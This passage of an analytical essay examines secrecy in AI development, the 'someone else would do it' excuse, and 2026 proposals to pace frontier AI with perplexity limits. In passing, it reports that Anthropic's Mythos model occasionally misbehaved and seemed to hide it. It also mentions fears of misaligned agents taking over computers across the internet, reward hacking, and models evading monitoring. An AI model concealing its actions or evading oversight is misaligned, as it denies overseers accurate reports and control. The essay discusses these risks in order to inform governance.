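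Rotblat's experience suggests that a project begun in fear of a rival can easily outlast that fear, because by then people have found other reasons to finish it. Anthropic has tried to settle in advance what it would do in such a case by promising to delay development if it clearly leads. It is uncertain whether Anthropic would keep this promise with a far more powerful model almost finished, and outsiders could hold the company to it only if they knew how far ahead the company was.

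### A weapons programme hidden behind a treaty

The Soviet Union kept a large biological weapons programme hidden from rivals for much longer. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and possession of such weapons, and then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

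In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. The authorities blamed infected meat, and the secret police confiscated hospital records. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but several respected scientists abroad found the meat explanation plausible. Two local pathologists had quietly kept notes and tissue samples from the victims. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

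Other governments learned about the scale of the programme mainly from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. By then the programme had stayed largely hidden for more than 15 years. A police state could control who travelled and who talked, the treaty provided no routine inspections, and a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. Technical methods for finding hidden AI projects would face a similar problem, since a data centre can serve many purposes.

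The secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme did nothing to slow a race, because the United States had already renounced such weapons in 1969. Alibek said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans had a secret programme too, and that he changed his mind only after visiting disused American sites in 1991. People who are deceiving a rival may find it hard to believe that the rival is telling the truth. The Soviet weapons also could not deter an enemy who did not know about them.

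Publicity can also do harm. In a 1999 memo Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that his organisation had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying they were easy to make. This supports hiding technical details and perhaps some warnings, but not hiding a large programme from the people living next to it.

### How long AI companies keep new models to themselves

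Companies have also begun to use AI models for important work before the public knows the models exist. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why this internal deployment can be riskier than selling the same model. Employees often use versions trained to comply with any request. They may let a model write code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, and they can change its instructions. Customers usually get a model with more safeguards and fewer permissions. Companies also use their best models for research that helps determine what they release next, so outsiders who study only released models see the results of decisions made months earlier.

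Apollo Research's report *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes internally deployed systems as the least transparent to AI researchers and notes a large gap in public information about how companies use them. Kokotajlo's guess of a three-to-nine-month wait before an announcement was based on impression rather than measurement. It can be checked only for companies that publish the dates when the wait began and ended.

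According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, employees could use an early version from 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April. That gap of six weeks was shorter than Kokotajlo's guess, but some of the abilities may have appeared earlier in training, and the public had to wait much longer to use anything comparable. Enikos (2026), a Greek news site, reports that Anthropic released a limited version called Fable 5, withdrew it under pressure from the American government, and received approval for a modified version at the end of June. Measured to that date, the gap was about four months.

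Epoch AI's capability index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so six weeks of progress adds less than two points. Six weeks would matter far more if AI were doing most of the research. A company might then build a model's successor, and perhaps the one after that, before anyone outside the company had heard of the original model.

A slowdown could widen the gap unless it also covers internal work. When Dario Amodei asked companies to slow down in September 2026, Elon Musk endorsed the idea but added, in Outlook India's paraphrase, that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of the newest models but not from a model that escaped control inside the company, and it would give the public less warning.

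### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at breaking into software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

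Anthropic decided not to sell the model to the public, although its safety framework did not require this. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It also offered up to $100 million in free use. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi compares the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI was cautious about a model whose effects it did not understand, and which proved harmless, whereas Anthropic had a list of specific attacks that its model could carry out.

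Mythos Preview was therefore withheld but not secret. Anyone could read a system card of more than 200 pages about its abilities and misbehaviour, and outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model. This is fairly close to what Kokotajlo recommended, though he wanted thousands of independent researchers to have access.

The restriction gave defenders useful time. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. But Anthropic had predicted from the start that other developers would soon have similar models. About three weeks after the announcement, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that OpenAI was giving its own specialised hacking model to selected defenders. Epoch AI estimated that by October open-weight models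 trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by only six to seven months. Withholding one model evidently delayed public access to this ability but did not stop rivals from developing it.

It also drew the government into deciding who could have the model. Transformer reports that the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access further, apparently because it worried about misuse and about having enough computing power for its own work. The White House had no specific legal authority to block a release and no published threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". AFP reported that the government later blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds, and that both companies complied until officials reversed the orders. In early August the government introduced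 a voluntary security review before release, but its terms remained unclear, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026).

Mythos is also an example of a closed group judging a dangerous system. Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's computers, so for the first time it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting employees use a model widely. The model passed, but during later testing and use, Anthropic saw rare cases in which it did things it clearly should not have done, and even rarer cases in which it seemed to hide them. Late in its evaluation, the company also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too heavily on monitoring its written reasoning. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was still low but said it might not have found every problem of this kind.

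The most capable model discussed in Anthropic's first Risk Report, published that same February, was an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. For six weeks, the public's best guide to the danger from Anthropic's models therefore left out Mythos, which the company's employees had just begun to use. Anthropic later published a separate risk report on Mythos with some passages removed. It lets its technical employees read those passages, plans to show them to some external reviewers, and asks both groups whether the redactions are justified. This is a sensible check on secrecy, although Anthropic chooses the reviewers.

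Anthropic deserves credit for being open about its own mistakes. Those mistakes are also evidence against relying on insiders alone, since a capable team with a strong interest in safety missed important problems until late in the process. A company less interested in safety could have made the same mistakes without disclosing them.

### Leaks, theft and intrusion

Anthropic failed to keep even the existence of Mythos secret. On 26 March Fortune (2026) reported that a publicly searchable data store had contained descriptions of the model, including a draft announcement. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model with some customers.

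Unauthorized users then had access to the model itself for at least two weeks, even though Anthropic considered it too dangerous to sell. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release and kept using the model regularly. Fortune (2026) adds that one of them worked for an outside contractor. They reportedly did not use the model for hacking, and nothing suggests that they copied its weights. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

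Earlier incidents involved other companies and different kinds of secrets:

- **Weights.** In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download.
- **Conversations about research.** The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public or the police.
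- **Hardware designs.** American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in 2024 with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

These cases mostly involved careless storage, contractors or insiders, and an AI company would struggle to operate without contractors and employees. They probably understate the problem, because thefts by competent spies don't make the news. The best-known companies have not publicly confirmed the theft of their leading models' weights, but OpenAI's silence in 2023 shows that a lack of announcements is weak evidence that no theft has happened. Rivals can also learn a lot without stealing anything, by distilling a company's models or hiring people who know what worked.

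A secret AI project would therefore have to be much better protected than today's companies. RAND judges that nobody can currently guarantee security against the most capable states, so such a project probably could not hide its methods from China for long. It might hide them for a few months, which could be decisive if AI were improving itself quickly. But this would work only if no spy were already inside the project.

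### What the law requires before release

Most product laws take effect when a company puts something on the market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Recent AI laws go further, but none of them lets outsiders see clearly what a company is running. The table draws mainly on Kwon and Casper's analysis from January 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
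|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Coverage of internal use | Large developers must assess the risks, including a model getting round human oversight | Nearly the same, but only for models with a link to New York | Probably covers a system that a company uses itself, though nobody has tested this |
| What regulators receive | Confidential summaries of catastrophic risk, normally every three months | Much the same | Mainly a general description of safety procedures, with detailed reports due when a model reaches the market |
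| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report at any stage of a model's life, even before release |
| Other help for regulators | Protection for whistleblowers whose job includes managing these risks | A register of large developers | Power to request further documents |

California's law requires companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but it does not define the word. A company could reasonably disagree with a regulator about whether use by a hundred engineers or in a single automated research project counts. The law also requires companies to explain how they secure unreleased weights, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes, which matters because weights can be stolen before a model is released.

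The public learns little from any of this. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* sends the summaries of internal risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and public records law does not apply to them, according to the Legislature's digest. Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a full account of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals. But officials receive only summaries, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither state can check them against the underlying tests.

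Timing creates another gap. Developers can retrain an internal model every day or give it new tools, and each change may look too small to report even if together the changes make the model far more capable. Under the EU's code, a company should reassess a model when it changes materially, but the company decides what is material. In the American states, companies submit regular summaries every three months, or on what an analysis by the California Legislature calls "another reasonable schedule". Mythos went from first internal use to public announcement in half the three-month interval. A company could follow the law and still not tell regulators about such a model until the model had done a great deal of work.

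The laws also depend on regulators knowing where to look. New York's register will identify which companies to ask but not which models those companies have. A bill in Congress would let federal officials demand code and weights, but its ban on deploying models without complying would apply only once a developer makes a model available to others. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could play a similar role, but so far they depend largely on the companies' consent.

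### Which secrets have held

Governments and companies have kept secrets from the public more successfully than from determined rivals. Congress funded the atomic bomb without knowing it, the people of Sverdlovsk did not know why their neighbours were dying, and OpenAI's users waited more than a year to hear about a break-in. The Soviet biological programme did deceive its rivals, but it relied on controls on speech and travel that neither a democracy nor an AI company could impose.

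How long a technical secret lasts also depends on how many outsiders are looking for the same thing. British government mathematicians had worked out public-key cryptography, which now protects online payments, by 1973. They kept their work classified, and American academics published the idea in 1976 without knowing that the British had found it first. IBM researchers found a powerful way of attacking codes in 1974 and kept it quiet at the request of the National Security Agency. Academics did not publish it until around 1990, when far more of them had begun to study the subject. Thousands of researchers at competing companies are now working on the same problems in AI, so its secrets are likely to be rediscovered quickly, as public-key cryptography was. A developer might hide a particular method for months, or with luck a year or two, but it could not hide that a new kind of system is possible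 once anyone had seen it work.

Secrecy has sometimes helped when it covered something specific. Withholding the graphite measurement may have delayed a rival, and Anthropic's restriction of access to a model gave software makers time to repair flaws. Hiding a whole programme has a much worse record. It did not keep the atomic bomb from Stalin, and it shut out the people best placed to object when Germany stopped being a threat or when anthrax escaped. If a company hid an AI capable of doing its own research, its foreign rivals might well find out before the legislators who could stop it.

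## Whether "someone else would do it" is a moral excuse

Suppose the developers are right about the facts, and a company that stopped would only leave its place to a rival. Whether it may then go on building is a moral question, which no measurement of capability lags can settle. The replacement excuse, "if I don't do it, someone else will", can express three different claims:

- My act makes no difference, because the same thing will happen anyway.
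- My act prevents something worse, because whoever took my place would do more harm.
- I am therefore not responsible for the result.

People often confuse the claim that an act makes no difference with the claim that it prevents something worse, although the same act cannot do both. Richard Seed, who promised to clone a human before anyone could ban it, claimed only that somebody would do it anyway. Sam Altman's 2015 email combined the claim that nobody could stop AI with the hope that someone other than Google would build it first. Anthropic's "calculated bet" is about preventing something worse, and so is the belief Jacob Coxon attributes to his former colleagues, that nobody else will act responsibly. None of these arguments shows that a builder bears no responsibility. A hired killer is still a murderer even if his client would have found somebody else.

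### George and the keener chemist

The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will remain even if George refuses, and that the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the research more zealously. He admits that this is partly why he wants George to take the job.

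Under utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce, George should accept the job because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams disagrees. He objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He holds that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. If George has to take the job because of what another man would do with it, that man's plans determine how George lives, and George must set aside convictions on which he has built his life. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's actions and deepest commitments.

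He thinks integrity can be outweighed. In his other example, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks Jim should probably do it, though he denies that this is obvious.

An AI company that expects its caution to save millions of lives would say it is in Jim's position, not George's. But Jim knows what will happen whichever choice he makes, while an AI company is guessing. The villagers also understand the offer and are begging him to accept it, whereas the public has not asked anyone to build superintelligence. Most Americans in the poll mentioned earlier wanted nobody to develop it until it was shown to be safe.

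The main objection to Williams is that other people may suffer so that George can keep a clear conscience. If the keener man invents a weapon that George would not have invented, George's integrity does not help its victims. Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), illustrates this with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov*. An angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire, because she once gave an onion to a beggar. When other sinners hold on to her, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks. Glover thinks we overvalue clean hands because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire a man who cannot bring himself to shoot a villager and still think he made the wrong choice.

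### When refusing seems to change nothing

Glover judges an act by the difference it makes to the total outcome. If it makes none, he accepts that it isn't wrong. But he thinks people reach that conclusion far too easily, often by treating a small difference as zero.

Glover imagines 100 bandits raiding a village where 100 people are each eating a bowl of 100 beans. If every bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly wronged somebody. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, no villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the whole village still goes hungry. Under his principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm equal to one lunch. By the same reasoning, a company that slightly speeds up the AI race is responsible for the danger it adds, even if nobody could detect it.

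Divisibility does not help with George, because the other chemist would do all the work George refused to do. Asking what would happen if everyone behaved like him does not help either. A full description of his choice includes that someone equally qualified would take the job, so the question becomes what would happen if everyone accepted a job that somebody else would otherwise fill, and the answer is the same as for George alone.

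Glover relies instead on side effects. George might find useful research to do, whereas the other applicant may have no interest in being useful. His refusal could slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and worked as slowly as he dared, he would have to deceive his employers every day, and the habit might spread to the rest of his life. Some effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls a spiral, as each refusal can make the next one easier. Something like this happened after Coxon resigned, when several colleagues said publicly that they shared his fears, though they kept their jobs.

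But Glover concedes that George might be so obscure, and his family so poor, that the side effects would not outweigh the benefits of the job. In that case he thinks George should take it.

People can easily imagine whichever side effects they need. Williams complains that philosophers cite remote and very uncertain consequences, and accept them only because they lead to the respectable answer. An AI company can justify joining the race by imagining that this will improve its rivals and the law, as readily as George can imagine that his refusal will improve the morals of chemists. The spread of safety frameworks gives Anthropic some evidence for its version, but it still has to subtract the harm done by intensifying competition from any benefit.

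Williams also thought George was too obscure to set a precedent, which is hardly true of a leading AI company. Glover oddly concludes that people should sometimes keep quiet about the excuse when it is sound. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains that people who heard it would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. Anthropic has published its version, which is more honest than keeping quiet but also gives every less careful company a respectable reason to continue.

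### Harm that several people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him, so each gunman can truthfully say that he made no difference. Judging each act only by its own effects would imply that neither did anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answers that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The group responsible is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here includes both gunmen but no bystanders.

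George does not fit this principle neatly. If he takes the job, the keener chemist never works in that laboratory, so they do not harm anyone together, as the gunmen do. George would join the other staff, and the laboratory might have to close if they all refused to work there. But he would make its research less harmful than his replacement would, and Parfit does not condemn everyone who takes part in a death. In another of his cases, someone has drunk poison and will die painfully within minutes. A second person kills him painlessly while saving somebody else's life. Parfit thinks the second person acts rightly, since the victim loses nothing that matters and somebody else survives.

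The AI companies are more like the gunmen, because the rivals they point to are already building. Each can truthfully say that its withdrawal would change little, but if their systems cause a disaster, they will have caused it together. To defend itself, a company therefore has to show that its presence makes things better, not just that it makes no difference.

Parfit's principle is less helpful to someone deciding what to do while the rest of the group carries on. A gunman who lowers his weapon saves nobody if the other is certain to fire. It still seems clear that he should lower it, but he gives up nothing of value by doing so. A company that believes it would give up vital safety research by stopping has a harder choice, and knowing that the group is acting wrongly does not help it weigh that loss. Parfit adds that people who could persuade their group to do something better ought to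 do so. A developer who says it would stop if the others did should therefore be working hard to get them to stop.

He also warns against ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are enormous. A nuclear engineer, for example, should not dismiss a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If a company's withdrawal would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, it would save an average of 800,000 of the eight billion people now alive, so "almost no difference" would be a poor excuse for staying. The same arithmetic favours building if the company's presence lowers the risk by that much. The choice therefore depends on an estimate that nobody can make to within a hundredth of a percentage point.

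### Replaceability in choosing a career

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2014) begins with jobs that do good rather than harm. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the next applicant would have saved nine, her taking the job saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill concludes that she might do more good by earning a high salary and giving most of it away, since whoever would otherwise have the high-paying job would probably keep the money.

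MacAskill extends this to what he calls morally controversial careers. An engineer at a petrochemical company contributes to climate change, but her replacement would have contributed at least as much. If she donates her salary, some people gain and nobody is worse off. He does not extend the argument to "reprehensible" work such as being a hit man or a concentration camp guard, partly because a person with a conscience probably couldn't do it. He ranks careers by how much good they do and does not claim that anyone has a duty to choose one.

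For the sake of argument, he accepts that Williams is right about George, but he thinks many people lack convictions that a controversial job would violate, and that others misunderstand what their convictions require. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx. If George opposed chemical weapons because they kill people, he could likewise decide that taking the job and slowing the research served this conviction best.

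MacAskill's most striking example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. He deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. The case for George taking the job also depends on his working with less zeal than his replacement. Anthropic can't claim to be doing the work less effectively than a replacement would, because it builds frontier models as fast as almost anyone and set a capability record in November 2026. It has to rely on its other work, such as safety research, much as the petrochemical engineer relies on her donations.

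Replacement is also seldom as simple as these examples suggest. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, points out that it sets off a chain of further replacements. If George gets the job, the keener chemist looks for another and displaces somebody else, and so on. The keener chemist may end up at a different weapons laboratory, in which case George has achieved much less than he thinks. A researcher whom Anthropic turns down may also go to OpenAI.

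A new AI company may displace nobody. Only one chemist can have George's job, but there is no fixed number of AI companies. Google stayed in the race after Altman and his colleagues founded OpenAI, and OpenAI stayed in it after some of its staff left to found Anthropic. In terms of the earlier formula, George is certain to displace the more dangerous man, while a new AI company has only some chance of displacing a more dangerous leader, so George's example makes joining the race look safer than it is.

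MacAskill and Todd founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which later played down replaceability. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that people well suited to a job are probably not especially replaceable. It advises asking for a much more detailed analysis from anyone who cites replaceability to claim a small impact. The excuse is therefore weaker for a chief scientist than for an ordinary engineer, because the more exceptional an AI researcher is, the less likely it is that somebody else would have done the same work as soon.

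A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog raises the psychological objection that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their earnings, but feel less to blame for the harm because they share that blame with everyone else in their industry. A developer may similarly take full credit for its safety research and regard the race as everybody's fault. MacAskill recognises a related danger, that colleagues will gradually change an idealist's values. He suggests that people declare their intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. Anthropic declared its intentions in its safety framework, then removed the pledge to pause when keeping it seemed too great a sacrifice.

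Even when the excuse justifies taking part, it does not remove responsibility. If George takes the job to slow the research, he is responsible for whether he does. If he starts to enjoy the work and catches up with the keener man, or if the keener man loses interest in weapons, George no longer has that justification. Joseph Rotblat accepted this when he left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had apparently given up on a bomb.

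### Experiments on the excuse

Economists have studied whether people behave worse when someone else might do the harm anyway. In 2013 Armin Falk and Nora Szech reported an experiment in which people could take money to let a mouse die. When people decided alone, 46% accepted €10. When buyers and sellers bargained in a market, 76% were willing to let a mouse die for that much or less. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

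Later work has cast doubt on that conclusion. The people deciding alone had chosen once, while those in the market had chosen repeatedly. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result, then added versions that separated the effect of repetition from the effect of trading, and found that repetition caused the decline. The original experiment is therefore poor evidence for the replacement excuse, although people often cite it to show how competition affects morals.

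*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested a situation closer to the one the excuse describes. People in groups of eight chose at the same time whether to kill for money, and eight mice died if even one person chose to kill. Significantly more people chose to kill than when each decided alone about one mouse. *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, an earlier version of the study by Falk and Szech, found that the less decisive people believed their own choice to be, the more likely they were to choose killing.

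Some of these people may have been reasoning correctly. If half of all participants would take the money, one person's refusal saves the eight mice only when the other seven also refuse, which happens in one group out of 128. Refusing therefore saves a sixteenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. The experiment shows that people respond to this difference, but not whether they are calculating accurately or making an excuse. Even an accurate calculation would not settle the moral question, since each of Parfit's gunmen could also calculate correctly that he made no difference.

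In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments to test whether people took a selfish action more readily when somebody else could take it if they refused. In the 2017 version of the paper, they reported that people did not use the excuse that someone else would do it if a social norm already classed the action as immoral. Where no such norm existed, people were more inclined to be selfish when another person could step in. In the 2023 version, they claim only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

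A norm may not be enough to restrain people in a busy market. *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, a research summary, cites a 2022 study by Ziegler and colleagues, who found that replacement reasoning explained a complete collapse of moral standards in markets where people could trade several units. People evidently can accept that something is wrong and still do it when they expect others to do it if they refuse.

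Together these studies are fairly good evidence that the excuse changes behaviour in some conditions. They cannot show whether it is ever sound, because an argument can tempt people and still be correct. They also do not show how much it influences AI developers, who make decisions about their careers and companies over several years, often believing their work will do enormous good. Developers might also use the excuse only to explain choices they had already made for money or out of curiosity.

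If Bartling and Özdemir are right about norms, the excuse should be more tempting in AI than in human cloning, which most people already considered wrong when Seed announced his plans. AI researchers have no comparable norm, since they are divided over whether to slow down. Someone could test this by telling half of a group of AI company staff that their profession had formally condemned a risky project, then asking the whole group whether they would join it if a rival would otherwise carry it out. If the condemnation made staff much less willing, a professional code might weaken the excuse even when a rival really would do the work.

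## Whether developers and states can slow down together

In an assurance game, developers will slow down together only if they trust one another, and that trust usually requires an agreement everyone can check. In 2026 the leading developers began publicly proposing agreements, but by early December they had not adopted a common limit on how capable AI may become or how fast it may improve.

### What the developers asked for

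In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. The signatories said that society might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier.

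The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who thought full speed was right in July could sign without contradicting themselves, which probably helped attract so many names. Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that companies would start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

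Jakub Pachocki went further in his essay of 6 September, where he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until developers shared safety standards. He wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce the companies' safety frameworks as conditions for further development. He thought the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly was that defenders would need them against other people's AI. He also wrote that his company, OpenAI, was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, though he did not claim that greatly speeding up research was the right choice for the field as a whole.

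Six days later Amodei called for an actual slowdown. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders enough time to confirm it, without halting training. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
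3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In January he had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". In September he said that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have used the time well. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the failures researchers need to understand, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

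He says the acceleration of AI progress since the summer and the Hugging Face incident convinced him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Both are reasons to want a slowdown, but they don't make one easier to arrange, and that difficulty had been Amodei's objection in January. The reaction to his essay was more encouraging on that point, since Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Amodei still opposes stopping. In a second essay on 30 November, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop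 if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed two principles. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because people might be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding even if it is perfectly aligned. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, starting with evidence that people can still monitor what their models are doing. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other tests to measure how close a model is to a threshold.

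### Perplexity as a speed limit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. To measure perplexity, developers run the model on text that they kept out of its training and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually followed. Then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

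A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss", and they measure it after pretraining, before they train the model further with rewards.

Pachocki published OpenAI's scores in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. The test text is OpenAI's own code. The percentages below show the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigns to the correct token, calculated from his figures on the assumption that they use natural logarithms.

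| Stage | Log-perplexity | Probability given to the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Small improvements in prediction have come with very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki prefers prediction scores to ordinary tests because models soon get nearly full marks on those tests, and because nobody could have said in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, outpacing progress on alignment. He proposes that developers commit not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for reading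 a model's written reasoning. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit or date.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. His main objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

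| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to use more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score. The safety rule could therefore make models less safe, which is more worrying after the Hugging Face incident.

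Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning, and he wants to combine it with other measurements. So he and Kaplan disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan would use capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next one.

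Perplexity scores are also hard to compare across companies. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and both affect the score. An independent body could partly solve this by testing every model on the same unpublished text and calculating scores per character instead of per token, but a company that had trained on similar text would still score better.

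Governments have mostly used a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training, and Kaplan's reply gives a reason to doubt it. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them far fewer. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so some very capable models may fall below the threshold meant to cover them.

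A cap on computing power alone would probably not have prevented the acceleration in Anthropic's progress that was under way when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. AP reported in November that METR, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

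### Reasons to refuse

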